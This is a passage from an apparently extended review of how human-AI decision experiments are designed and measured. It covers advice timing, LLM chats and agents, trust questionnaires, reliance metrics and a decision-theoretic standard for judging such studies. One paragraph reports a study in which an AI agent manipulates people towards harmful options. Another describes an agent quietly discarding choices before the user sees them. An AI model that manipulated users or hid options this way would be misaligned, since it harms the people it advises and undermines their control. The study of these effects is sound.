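Under AI-first assistance, the participant reads the profile with the AI's prediction beside it. Gomez and colleagues warn that this can cause anchoring, a tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. If she answers "above", the researcher can't tell whether the AI changed her answer, because she gave none before seeing the prediction.

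In AI-follow assistance, participants make a decision before seeing the model's prediction. If the model disagrees, following its advice means reexamining the case and overruling themselves, which takes effort. Fogliato and colleagues found that clinicians reading medical images this way rarely revised a provisional diagnosis when the AI contradicted it. This order makes the AI's influence easiest to measure, but it may also reduce that influence.

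With optional requests, she may feel sure of her answer and never look at the prediction. The researcher will still count her answer as one given "with AI". Suppose that participants are right on 65% of profiles alone and 75% when they see the prediction, and that they ask for it on 40 profiles out of 100. If those 40 are typical, the average "with AI" is

$$0.6 \times 65 + 0.4 \times 75 = 69$$

The measured benefit is 4 percentage points, compared with 10 if everyone always sees the prediction, even though the model and its effect on anyone who looks at the prediction are the same. If people mostly ask for help on profiles they find hard, the size of the shortfall becomes difficult to predict.

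The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) tests the effects of such differences. The team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, randomly assigned about 4,000 adults in Britain and the United States to four groups, which all worked on a set of decision problems. Some problems were designed to reveal well-known errors, such as continuing with a bad plan because of money already spent. The first group had no AI. The second could click to open a chat assistant called Pip. The third had easier access to Pip, and the fourth had the same access as the third but to a version that encouraged them to reflect. After removing the fastest 5% in each group, the researchers had 3,793 participants. A paper with only one of the three Pip groups would describe it as the group with the language model, and readers would have no reason to suspect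 that the other two designs might have given different results.

### Other meanings of "pattern"

*Patterns of human – AI interaction in Collaborative Decision Support Systems* (Triantafyllopoulos, Paxinou and Kalles, 2026) sorts 137 publications into five patterns. The last column of the table gives their closest equivalents in Gomez and colleagues' scheme.

| Pattern | Publications | Closest equivalent |
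|---|---|---|
| Advisory or consultative | 53 (39%) | AI-first, AI-follow and most secondary assistance |
| Multi-agent or group-based | 53 (39%) | "Others" |
| Dialogical or iterative | 17 (12%) | AI-guided dialogue and some adjustments |
| Co-creation or parameterization | 11 (8%) | User-guided adjustments |
| Autonomous or supervised | 3 (2%) | Delegation |

This scheme combines several questions that Gomez and colleagues keep apart or leave out, including how many parties take part and how much the AI does alone. It makes group decisions visible, such as those of a hospital board that discusses cancer cases with an AI's recommendations in front of it, but it doesn't record the order of events. Both reviews include an experiment by Vössing and colleagues on forecasting a restaurant's revenue. Gomez and colleagues code it as AI-first and request-driven, while the other review codes it only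 as advisory.

Dialogue accounts for 12% of publications in the survey by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues and for 6 of 131 sequences, or about 5%, in the Gomez survey. This difference is not evidence of growth, because the surveys differ in what they include and how they classify it. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues gave each publication a single label, and they used the dialogue label for some systems without any conversation, such as one that lets clinicians explore how a prediction of sepsis would change under other conditions. They included only work with an explicit focus on ethics. Their corpus also includes work other than experiments on human decisions, such as a method for traffic lights to negotiate priority for buses and a simulation of self-driving vehicles.

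Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude that decision support systems are becoming more interactive, but they don't break their counts down by year, so the counts can't show a change over time. The coding also shows signs of haste. The team used ChatGPT to suggest codes and draft summaries, and people made the final decisions. The review describes an experiment by Ling and colleagues as "cardiovascular screening", perhaps because someone, or ChatGPT, misread the abbreviation "CV"; the experiment was about screening job applicants' résumés.

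*Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (2025) uses the word "pattern" more loosely still, defining use patterns as a structured coordination of interactions between people and AI. Its four main categories, drawn from 51 studies, are decision support systems, coordination of tasks and resources, trust and transparency, and simulation and training. These are topics, so a reader who knows that a study is about trust and transparency still doesn't know who acted first or what the AI provided. *In the Shadow of Judgment*, a review of 1,493 articles from 2016 to 2024, names conceptual ambiguity as an obstacle to combining the literature, and the different uses of "pattern" are a fair example.

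### Conversation with language models

Gomez and colleagues' search ended in June 2023, too early to include much work on large language models (LLMs), which power chat assistants such as ChatGPT. The four papers they cite for AI-guided dialogue involve much narrower systems. Participants stated their requirements for a house or a trip, described their symptoms, or identified the features of a bird, and the system then proposed an answer. Three of the four used a simulated AI, and the fourth used a simple model.

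*Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers on decisions supported by LLMs, found by searching a computing database and a general scientific one and following up references. It derives 17 "archetypes", or recurring arrangements of roles between a person and an LLM. The papers include experiments with participants, but also systems that developers only intend for a person to review. The review is therefore more a catalogue of designs than a survey of experiments, and some of the 17 archetypes may not have been tested on people.

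The team then applied different archetypes to real medical diagnostic cases and found that the choice of archetype could change the LLM's output and the resulting decision. This is a serious problem for the older categories. In an experiment like the one on income, the model's prediction for a given profile stays the same whether it appears before or after the participant's guess, so researchers can vary the order and attribute any difference in accuracy to the order. With an LLM, a new role usually requires a new prompt, which can produce different advice.

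Suppose doctors make better diagnoses when an LLM comments on their reasoning than when it proposes a diagnosis. The comments may have made the doctors think harder. But the LLM may also have been right more often when commenting, in which case the doctors received better advice. Researchers could separate the two explanations by scoring the LLM's output in each condition as well as the doctors' decisions.

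Participants also influence the advice through the inputs they write. Chappidi and colleagues say earlier research on algorithmic decisions seldom had to consider these inputs, and they cite work in which small details of a prompt, such as a pronoun, changed the output. Researchers can't describe the treatment completely in advance, because part of it depends on what each participant types.

Lai and colleagues' categories describe the content of a chat assistant's reply well enough, but they don't describe an experimental condition in which participants chat freely. For example, a participant might ask whether a rash needs a doctor's attention. The assistant recommends waiting (a prediction), says the rash is very likely harmless (a statement of confidence), mentions the absence of fever (feature importance), and notes that a fever would change the advice (a counterfactual). Another participant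 might ask only for a yes or no, and a third might argue with the assistant for ten minutes, so researchers would have to code the transcripts to find out what assistance each person received.

The same labels can also cover different kinds of information. The $40,000 for extra space is part of the house price model's calculation, whereas the assistant's remark about fever is generated text, like the recommendation itself, and may not describe what led to that recommendation. "Very likely" may not be a probability that anyone has checked against outcomes. Lai and colleagues have a category for explanations that a model writes in ordinary language, but only three papers in their table belong to it, so the earlier experiments offer little guidance on how people respond to such explanations.

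Gomez and colleagues' building blocks describe a conversation somewhat better. A coder could record that a person supplies facts, requests an answer, receives it, and asks for changes, and could repeat the sequence as often as necessary. The seven patterns fit less well. In the dialogue pattern, the AI guides the exchange, whereas in an ordinary chat the user usually leads. The group that could open Pip with a click fits the pattern for optional requests. The group with easier access is harder to place, because having easy access to an assistant differs from seeing its answer next to the case.

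A chat window doesn't show how the advice is produced. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes LLMs that recommend a decision directly, and a system in which the LLM only interprets the user's question and matches it to an answer that people wrote beforehand. Participants could find the two almost identical, but an LLM that gives its own recommendation can invent a reason or contradict itself. With prewritten answers, researchers keep much of the control they would have in a simulated study.

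In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants rated a set of options, talked with an AI agent, and then rated the options again. The researchers treated the highest-rated option as the participant's choice and recorded whether people moved towards the best option, moved towards a harmful one, or didn't change. The assistance is AI-follow in its order of events and a dialogue in its form, so two of the older labels apply together. Lai and colleagues record whether a model is accurate, which was enough when the worst an adviser could do was make a mistake. But neither survey has a category for what the system's designers want people to choose, so an experiment on manipulation could receive the same codes as one on honest advice.

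### Agents that act

Systems that carry out a series of actions for a user are harder still to classify. Suppose a buyer asks an agent to find a supplier. The agent decides which firms to contact, discards some of the quotes, and presents a recommendation, which the buyer approves. A coder who looks only at the last step would classify this as AI-first assistance, because the buyer sees an answer and makes the final decision. But the buyer has also delegated several earlier decisions, perhaps without noticing, and can't choose a good offer that the agent has discarded.

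Gomez and colleagues' delegation pattern covers people who give up control entirely and people who supervise afterwards. They suggest extending it to cases where several agents divide the work. Their examples mostly involve a single handover, such as a sum of money to invest or an image to classify. For an agent like the buyer's, a coder would need to list every choice the agent makes and note whether the person sees each one and can still reverse it.

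The more recent reviews add little evidence on this point. Chappidi and colleagues excluded autonomous agents meant to bypass human intervention. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found only three publications for their autonomous or supervised pattern. One is about drones that look for potholes while an operator watches, and another compares degrees of human control over drones in rescue and defence scenarios. The third proposes systems that unobtrusively adjust a person's surroundings and make small decisions for them, with an option to override, so the person may not know there was a decision to make.

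## How outcomes are measured

Researchers can record whether a participant's answer is right, how long it took, whether it matches the AI's, and what the participant thinks of the system afterwards. Lai and colleagues divide these outcome measures into two groups. The first covers the quality and speed of the decision and how satisfying or tiring the task was. The second covers whether people understand the AI, trust and rely on it, and find it fair and usable. A measure is subjective if participants report it and objective if researchers calculate it from what participants do.

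| Outcome | Subjective measures | Objective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the decision | Confidence in the decision, self-rated accuracy | Accuracy, false positive rate, Brier score |
| Speed | None in the surveyed papers | Time on the task |
| Satisfaction and effort | Frustration, mental demand, workload | Number of words in written feedback |
| Understanding of the AI | Self-rated understanding | Guessing the AI's output, quizzes |
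| Trust and reliance | Self-rated trust, willingness to use the system | Accepting advice, switching to the AI's answer |
| Fairness of the AI | Perceived fairness | Following unfair recommendations |
| Satisfaction with the AI and its usability | Helpfulness, ease of use | Time spent with the system |

### Accuracy, time and effort

Accuracy is the most common measure of the decision. The survey's table cites 27 papers for accuracy or the error rate, 17 for time on the task, and 11 for ratings of satisfaction, effort or difficulty.

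Accuracy gives every error the same weight. If 20 of 100 scans show a tumour, a doctor who misses ten tumours and a doctor who raises ten false alarms are both right 90% of the time. Some researchers therefore report the false negative rate, the share of real cases a person misses (50% for the first doctor and 0% for the second). Others report the false positive rate, the share of healthy cases a person flags (0% and 12.5%). For answers on a percentage scale, Green and Chen used the Brier score, under which an answer of 30% for a defendant who is arrested again scores 0.51. One team had no ground truth and measured how often people's labels agreed with each other.

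Time is hard to interpret as an outcome measure. An AI working alone is almost always faster than a person with an AI, so Lai and colleagues ask what role speed should play in tasks that need both. Most researchers treat extra time as a drawback, but in an experiment with a drawing game, Cai and colleagues used the time people spent with the system as a sign of interest and satisfaction. An explanation that adds two minutes to a session could therefore be rated worse or better depending on which approach a study takes.

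### Guessing the AI's answer and making the decision

In the survey by Lai and colleagues, nine papers asked participants to rate their understanding of the AI, and 13 tested it by forward simulation, a proxy task in which participants guess the model's output. The two kinds of measure can give different results. The survey cites work by Chromik and colleagues on an illusion of understanding, in which people believe they understand a model better than they do.

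Researchers who compare explanations by forward simulation, in which people predict the AI's output, often assume that explanations that improve these predictions will also help people use the AI's advice. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from this kind of proxy task carry over to real decisions.

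Two online experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. It explained half of its answers by showing four similar plates and the other half by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 participants saw the true fat content and the explanation, and guessed what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 participants judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no AI.

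| Experiment | Measure | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the AI's answer | Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Guessing the AI's answer | Correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| Making the decision | Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Making the decision | Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Making the decision | Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

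Participants who guessed the AI's answer trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates, and 62% preferred that explanation. Those who made the decision themselves trusted it more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that explanation. A team that ran only the first experiment would have recommended the wrong explanation for people making real decisions.

The second experiment also showed that the more trusted explanation helped people catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. Participants followed 52% of the AI's wrong recommendations when the explanation was a list of ingredients, compared with 37% when it showed similar plates. Overall accuracy barely reflects this difference. Because the AI was right on three-quarters of the cases, the figures in the table imply about 74% accuracy with similar plates and 73% with ingredients. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy.

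The differences in trust are small, at most a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. They are less certain about the cause, but suggest that people who have to study the explanations prefer the easier kind, while people making a decision skip the harder kind and accept the advice. Participants in the first experiment did rate the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding, but the researchers didn't ask about mental demand in the second.

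In a third study, 11 people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as in the experiment on guessing the AI's answer. The researchers suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations. They may be right, but eight out of 11 could easily be chance, and graduate students may differ from Mechanical Turk workers in other ways.

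Other experiments show that ratings can be a poor guide to performance. Buçinca and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen in which participants who were more confident in their performance tended to perform worse. A high trust rating is a good outcome only if the system is trustworthy. In another experiment, by Lakkaraju and Bastani, participants were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when they saw misleading explanations as when the explanations revealed the bias.

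### Trust as an attitude

Vereschak and colleagues examined how researchers study trust at each stage of an experiment. They searched the ACM Digital Library, which returned 5,026 papers, read 254 in full and kept 83, all of which report results about people's trust in AI. As well as on-screen advice, the corpus covers robots, virtual agents and automated vehicles, even if a paper did not call them AI.

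Only 22 of the 83 papers define trust, and they use 11 different definitions. The most common, used in ten papers, is John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as an attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

Vereschak and colleagues identify three elements of trust, which they illustrate with a seriously ill patient whose doctor proposes a treatment. The patient is vulnerable, because the treatment may fail or have severe side effects. A patient who trusts the doctor also has positive expectations, meaning they think a bad outcome is unlikely. Finally, trust is an attitude, so it may not lead to action. The patient might trust the doctor but be unable to afford the treatment, or might accept it without trust because there is no alternative.

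All 11 definitions describe trust as an attitude, and eight mention positive expectations, but only three mention vulnerability. The team prefers the term "confidence" when vulnerability is missing and uses "distrust" when positive expectations are missing. It regards distrust as a separate construct, not simply a low level of trust.

To study trust in this sense, researchers have to give participants something to lose and some reason to expect good advice, then ask about their attitude. Many do not, and in 12 studies participants had nothing at stake. Of the 65 quantitative studies, 20 used real consequences, such as money or a delay after each wrong answer, and 48 used virtual ones, such as game points or a simulated car accident. Virtual danger is not always convincing. Participants rated the credibility of one simulated emergency evacuation at 1.5 out of 7.

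Some researchers create positive expectations by stating the system's accuracy, and others by making its first recommendations correct. Vereschak and colleagues warn that an early mistake can have a lasting effect on trust, and that a mistake near the end can distort the final ratings. Two systems with the same accuracy could therefore receive different trust scores because their errors came at different times. Researchers who ask about trust only once, after the session, cannot see how it changed during the session. Of the 55 studies with questionnaires, 22 asked only at the end and 13 asked after every trial.

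The questionnaires vary as much as the definitions. Vereschak and colleagues found 21 different trust questionnaires in the 32 papers that used one with several questions. In 19 of these papers, the researchers had changed the original, for example by removing questions, and in eight they did not report what they had changed. Vereschak and colleagues found no case in which researchers validated the altered version. Another 24 papers used a single question, such as how much participants trusted the algorithm's predictions.

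Lai and colleagues likewise report that researchers often write their own questions and don't publish them, which makes a study hard to repeat. This seems to conflict with Vereschak's finding that all but one of the 32 papers started from an existing questionnaire, but Lai and colleagues were describing questions about every construct, including satisfaction and understanding, and they give no count. Unreported changes to a well-known questionnaire also make a study hard to repeat.

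Even an unchanged questionnaire may not measure what researchers want. In the most popular one, used in 11 of the 32 papers, five of the 11 questions are about distrust, and researchers reverse the answers to those five before adding them to the score. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who finds a system dependable but is also wary of it might answer 5 to both a question about trust and a question about distrust. Reversing the distrust answer turns it into a 1, so the average is 3. Someone with no opinion who answers 3 to both gets the same score. If trust and distrust are separate attitudes, the score hides a difference that will affect how these two people use the system.

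Fewer than half of the papers reported statistics on how well the questionnaire worked with their own participants. Those that did often gave only Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who score high on one question tend to score high on the others. A high alpha doesn't show that the questions measure trust, because answers to five questions about whether a robot is pleasant could also be consistent.

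A few teams tried to measure trust without questionnaires by recording participants' heart rates or skin conductance, on the theory that people under stress trust less. None found a relationship between these measurements and trust.

### Reliance as behaviour

Researchers can also measure reliance by looking at what people do with the advice. Reliance depends on trust, but also on workload, time pressure, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of checking. Lai et al. and Vereschak et al. both object when a paper presents such behaviour as a direct measure of trust. Of the 66 quantitative papers Vereschak et al. reviewed, 25 used behavioural measures, but only four distinguished following right advice from following wrong advice.

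Vereschak and colleagues use "reliance" and "compliance" inconsistently in their survey. In one part, "reliance" means following a recommendation and "compliance" means asking for one. The part on measures swaps these meanings, so "overreliance" there means asking for advice when asking is too burdensome, and "overcompliance" means what most other researchers call over-reliance.

Raees and Papangelis list the measures in 22 papers on appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow the AI when it is right and reject its advice when it is wrong. An example shows how these measures differ. Two participants, A and B, answer the same ten yes-or-no cases with help from an AI that is right on eight. Both first answer alone and get seven right. They disagree with the AI on five cases, the two it gets wrong and three it gets right. After seeing the AI's advice on these five cases, A follows all of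 it, while B rejects both wrong recommendations and two of the three right ones. Neither changes an answer that already matched the AI's.

| Measure | Calculation | Papers (of 22) | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct final answers / all cases | 16 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Agreement | Final answers that match the AI's / all cases | 8 | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| Switching | Changes to the AI's answer / first answers that differed from it | 8 | 5/5 | 1/5 |
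| Over-reliance | Wrong recommendations followed / wrong recommendations | 13 | 2/2 | 0/2 |
| Under-reliance | Right recommendations rejected / right recommendations | 8 | 0/8 | 2/8 |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Correct final answers / cases of first disagreement | 5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Relative AI reliance | Changes to the AI's answer / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right | 10 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
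| Relative self-reliance | First answers kept / cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong | 9 | 0/2 | 2/2 |

Participants A and B both improve from 70% to 80% accuracy, so a paper that reports only accuracy would describe them as equally good users of the AI. Accuracy after disagreement doesn't distinguish them either. But A would make every mistake the AI makes, while B catches the AI's mistakes but also rejects some of its good advice. If the AI got worse, A's accuracy would fall too, and B might do better than A.

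Agreement and switching do separate A from B, but they can't show who used the advice well. A's agreement of 100% would be ideal with a perfect AI and terrible with one that is usually wrong. Over-reliance and under-reliance show which kind of mistake each person makes. In a yes-or-no task, these two measures and the AI's accuracy $a$ determine the person's accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - aU - (1 - a)O$$

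where $U$ is under-reliance and $O$ is over-reliance. For A, this gives $1 - 0.8 \times 0 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.8$, and for B, $1 - 0.8 \times 0.25 - 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, right recommendations are four times as common as wrong ones, so under-reliance costs four times as much accuracy as the same rate of over-reliance. A warning that cuts over-reliance from 50% to 30% would raise accuracy by 4 percentage points, but an increase in under-reliance of only 5 points would cancel the gain. Researchers who report only over-reliance would present the warning as a success.

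Researchers don't always calculate over-reliance the same way, however. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis divide by the number of initial disagreements. They count as over-reliance the cases where a person changes a right answer to a wrong one because of the AI, and as under-reliance the cases where the final answer is wrong despite right advice. By these formulas, A's over-reliance and B's under-reliance are both 2/5, or 40%, instead of 100% and 25%. A's problem therefore looks as large as B's, rather than four times as large.

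### Did the advice change the decision?

Raees and Papangelis trace part of this variety to three views of appropriate reliance. In a yes-or-no case, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible combinations. The views differ in how they label these combinations.

The traditional view, used in ten of the papers, considers only the advice and the final answer. A person who accepts wrong advice over-relies on the AI, even if they had already given the same wrong answer alone. Schemmer and colleagues object that this treats coincidental agreement as the AI's influence. Their appropriateness view, used in ten more recent papers, counts only the cases where the AI could have made a difference, which are those where only the person or only the AI was right at first. The last two measures in the table come from this view.

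The objection matters for the experiment on meals. When the AI was wrong and listed ingredients, participants were wrong 52% of the time, which the traditional view counts as over-reliance. But participants without AI were wrong on 54% of all cases. If the AI's errors fell on meals of ordinary difficulty, people might have made about as many mistakes on those meals without the advice. The comparison is rough because the group without AI had only 18 people. Buçinca and colleagues still have good evidence that participants caught more of the AI's errors when it showed similar plates, but the 52% doesn't measure how many mistakes the AI caused.

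One drawback of the appropriateness view, besides requiring a first answer, is that it uses few cases. If a participant answers 20 questions, the AI is wrong on four, and the participant is right on half of those, then relative self-reliance depends on only two answers. The view also leaves out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, although wrong advice could still do harm there by making a hesitant person certain.

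The third view, which Cabitza and colleagues call technology dominance, appears in only two papers. It labels all eight histories by whether they ended well or badly. If a person and the AI both start with the wrong answer and the person then finds the right one, this counts as "beneficial under-reliance". The same case counts as appropriate under the traditional view, and the appropriateness view does not cover it.

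### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can follow advice part of the way. Researchers often measure this with the weight of advice:

$$\text{WOA} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

If a participant first values a house at $200,000, the AI suggests $250,000, and the participant settles on $220,000, the weight of advice is 20,000/50,000, or 0.4. A value of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, which would give 2.5 here and be undefined for someone who ignored the advice.

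If researchers code "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, the same formula also works for yes-or-no questions. It is undefined when the first answer matches the advice, because the denominator is zero. When they differ, it is 1 if the person switches and 0 if they don't, so its average is the switching rate, 5/5 for A and 1/5 for B. Like the switching rate, the formula measures how much the advice changed people's answers but not whether they should have changed them.

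The measure can be misleading in some situations. A participant who starts at $248,000 and ends at $254,000 has a weight of advice of 3, because the first estimate was very close to the AI's. Someone who moves away from the advice, from $200,000 to $180,000, gets −0.4. If researchers use absolute values, as in that appendix, this person gets 0.4, the same as someone who moved towards the AI's estimate. A paper that reports an average weight of advice needs to explain how it handled such cases.

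### Common measures and the values behind them

Lai and colleagues call for common metrics and a shared understanding of what each means. If one team reports trust on its own five-question scale and another reports how often people switch to the AI's answer, readers cannot tell whether the results agree. Common measures would also make it harder for researchers to choose, perhaps unintentionally, the outcome that makes their system look best.

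For yes-or-no tasks where participants give a first answer, researchers would only need to publish how often each of the eight histories occurred in each condition. Readers could then calculate every measure in the table of A and B, with either denominator for over-reliance. This would be a small addition to a paper, and researchers wouldn't have to agree on which view of reliance is correct.

Other tasks are less suited to a standard set of measures. Raees and Papangelis point out that most reliance measures assume that a task has a fixed correct answer and that a person either accepts or rejects the AI's output. Generative AI's output can be partly right, and people can use only part of it. Lai and colleagues also warn researchers against limiting themselves to existing measures, because the field is so young.

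Lai and colleagues are also concerned that measures reflect values, and that if a field adopts a measure widely, researchers will design systems that do well on it. They see such a value in the field's emphasis on the quality of decisions, with much less attention to the experience of the people who make them. Accuracy also reflects a value judgement, because it counts a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad. So does the choice of which kind of reliance to measure. More papers in the Raees and Papangelis review measure over-reliance than under-reliance, although rejecting good advice can do more damage when the AI is accurate.

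Most measures also describe only the person using the system. In 75 of the experiments that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed (about 94%), participants were direct users. Lai and colleagues ask researchers to consider what matters to others, such as the people whose lives a decision affects. A patient might care whether the doctor can explain the diagnosis, and a defendant might care whether the judge considered their circumstances. Measures of accuracy and reliance don't cover either concern.

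Some effects also take longer to appear than a typical session lasts. Researchers rarely measure whether people lose their own skills when they rely on AI, though Raees and Papangelis recommend it. They would have to test people without the AI after a period of using it, because a doctor's accuracy with AI can stay high while their ability to read a scan alone declines.

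## Whether the designs support the claims made from them

Measures such as accuracy and over-reliance compare participants' decisions with recorded outcomes. But a poor score doesn't show that participants reasoned badly if the researchers never gave them enough information to find the best answer. Three audits look for gaps like this between designs and claims, covering what participants know, which studies reviewers count as evidence about human-AI teams, and how people change as they get used to an algorithm.

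### The parts of a decision problem

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, base their standard on statistical decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. They later published a revised version as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2025). In their running example, a person decides with an AI's help whether to book a flight that might be late.

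The problem has four parts. The uncertain state is whether the flight will be delayed. The signals are what the person sees, such as the airline, the departure time and the AI's prediction, together with a model of how they arise, which describes how often each signal goes with a delay. The available actions are to book or not to book. The scoring rule gives the value of each action in each state:

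| | No delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Don't book | −$0.50 | +$0.80 |

A rational agent uses the signals to work out the probability of each state, $q$, and then picks the action with the highest expected score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\,[S(a, \theta)]$$

Here $\theta$ is the state and $S$ is the scoring rule. If the chance of a delay is $d$, booking earns $0.5 - 1.5d$ on average and not booking earns $-0.5 + 1.3d$. These averages are equal when $d$ is about 36%, so the best policy is to decline any flight with a higher chance of delay.

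Suppose the signals imply a 40% chance of delay. Declining earns 2 cents on average, while booking loses 10 cents. The flight will still be on time 60% of the time, and a researcher who scores answers against outcomes will then mark declining as wrong. Under the standard, declining is right because it was the best choice given what the person knew. Researchers should also pay and evaluate participants by the same rule. If they pay by this table but report plain accuracy, the chance of delay above which declining counts as correct rises from 36% to 50%, and they will count some sensible decisions as mistakes.

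Hullman and colleagues distinguish four reasons why participants who know all four parts of the problem can still do worse than the rational agent. Participants might have a wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the display, revise their beliefs incorrectly, or choose the worse action given those beliefs. They might also have misunderstood the instructions, which is hard to rule out. If researchers leave out part of the problem, they can't tell any of these errors from a reasonable guess about the missing part.

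### When good reasoning looks like over-reliance

Hullman and colleagues point out that two AI systems can have the same accuracy but make opposite kinds of error. For example, suppose participants judge whether each of 100 defendants will reoffend. The AI predicts that 30 will, and the researchers tell participants only that it is right 80% of the time. Assume also that the defendants' profiles add nothing useful to the AI's prediction.

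| | All errors are false alarms | All errors are missed reoffenders |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged defendants who reoffend | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Other defendants who reoffend | 0 of 70 | 20 of 70 |
| Accuracy of following every prediction | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of always answering "no" | 90% | 50% |

Participants who knew that the errors were all false alarms would ignore the flags and be right 90% of the time. But the 80% figure fits both columns. A participant who considers the two equally likely should follow the AI, because she would estimate a flagged defendant's chance of reoffending at 67% (the average of 33% and 100%).

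If the errors are false alarms, she will follow all 20 wrong recommendations, and her over-reliance will be 100%. But she will have made the best decisions possible with the information she had. A researcher who concludes that she trusts the AI too much, or that the display makes people uncritical, is judging her by information she never received.

If the participant had also known that only 10 of the 100 defendants reoffend, she could have worked out from the AI's 30 flags and 20 errors that all 20 errors were false alarms. If she had still followed every flag, the researchers would have had good grounds for criticising her decisions.

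### How many studies meet the standard

The team applied the standard to 46 studies sampled from Lai and colleagues' list. It excluded seven because they dealt with topics such as perceived fairness or people's reactions to recommended music and films. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions.

| Did participants have enough information to find the best decision? | Studies |
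|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 (18%) |
| Only in some conditions | 3 (8%) |
| No | 25 (64%) |
| The paper gives too little detail to tell | 4 (10%) |

The 26% in the abstract (10 of 39) therefore includes every study that met the standard "in at least one treatment condition". Only 18% met it in every condition. Hullman and colleagues also write in the 2025 version that "at best" over 70% of the studies gave participants no chance to do well by the researchers' own criteria. That figure counts the four unclear studies as failures, but in the best case all four would have passed and the share would be 64%.

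The count has changed. Hullman first described the work in a 2024 blog post, *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, whose abstract gave the count as 6 of 35 studies (17%). At that stage the team had set aside 11 of the 46 studies, some because they only described behaviour, such as how accurately people guess whether defendants reoffend. Whether a paper describes people's decisions or criticises them is evidently a matter of judgement.

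The sample includes some familiar experiments. An experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen on pre-trial risk met the standard, but the one on the fat content of meals did not. Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive hotel reviews met it only in some conditions.

Seven studies used the same scoring rule for payment and analysis, 25 did not, and most of the rest didn't report enough detail. According to the coding table in the 2024 version, only four of the 39 studies both gave participants enough information in every condition and used one rule throughout. Even four may be too many, because the table records flat pay for one of them, and the team reasons that paying everyone the same and then reporting accuracy means using two different rules.

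The team also found that researchers rarely compared participants with the best score they could have reached. In the income experiment, which is not in the sample, participants fell about 30 percentage points short of a perfect score, but nobody could have been right every time from eight facts and a prediction. Only about 5 points of that shortfall were certainly avoidable, because participants would have gained that much by always following the model.

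Another common problem is that researchers tell participants how accurate the AI was on test data, but its accuracy is different on the cases participants see. Participants who receive feedback then have to decide whether to believe the stated accuracy or their own experience.

These counts depend on how two people read the papers. They divided the sample between them and discussed the difficult cases, but report no agreement statistic. Readers can also disagree about whether participants have enough information. In one invented example, Hullman and colleagues say that a confidence score is insufficient if it gives the chance that the model is right based on a defendant's features but not on the model's prediction as well. But most models always make the same prediction for the same features, so the score would already account for the prediction. Their other objection, that participants can't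 know what "the model's confidence in its prediction" means, is more convincing.

The sample is also old, so the audit does not cover more recent experiments with language models. The papers are supposed to date from 2018 to 2021, although three are from 2013, 2015 and 2017.

### Objections to the standard

Hullman argues that people bring different goals and beliefs to an experiment than to the real decision. If researchers don't tell participants how many defendants reoffend, each participant has to guess, and nothing suggests that these guesses resemble what judges believe. Leaving out the figure therefore doesn't necessarily make an experiment more realistic, even though judges aren't given it either.

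This is a good answer to the claim that vagueness makes a task realistic, but it doesn't show that stating probabilities makes a laboratory task more like a court. Hullman and colleagues accept that applying any experiment to the real world involves "a leap of faith". The objection also overstates what the standard requires, because researchers don't have to state probabilities if they show participants enough past cases with their outcomes. Judges may learn from cases too, though they often don't find out how a case turned out.

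The team uses the rational agent as a fixed point of comparison, so that researchers can say how far participants fell short of it and perhaps why. Some readers object that people are not rational agents, but the team doesn't claim that they are.

A more practical objection, which the team accepts, is that a randomised comparison remains informative even if participants know very little. If people are randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and those with it are more accurate, researchers can conclude that the AI raised accuracy on that task, but not that the people without it decided badly. This makes the problem considerably less serious, because many of the results in the surveys are differences between conditions. But three of the 39 studies gave participants enough information in only some of their conditions. When such a study finds a difference, the group that did better may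 have received an easier problem.

The standard is hardest to apply when the actions are open-ended. A reader of Hullman's post who studies patients whose condition suddenly worsens wrote that a clinician might do anything from hanging a bag of fluids to calling an emergency team. If the treatment works, the predicted crisis never happens, so there may be no record of whether the prediction was right. To write a scoring rule for such a case, researchers have to reduce it to a few choices, which may remove what makes the decision difficult.

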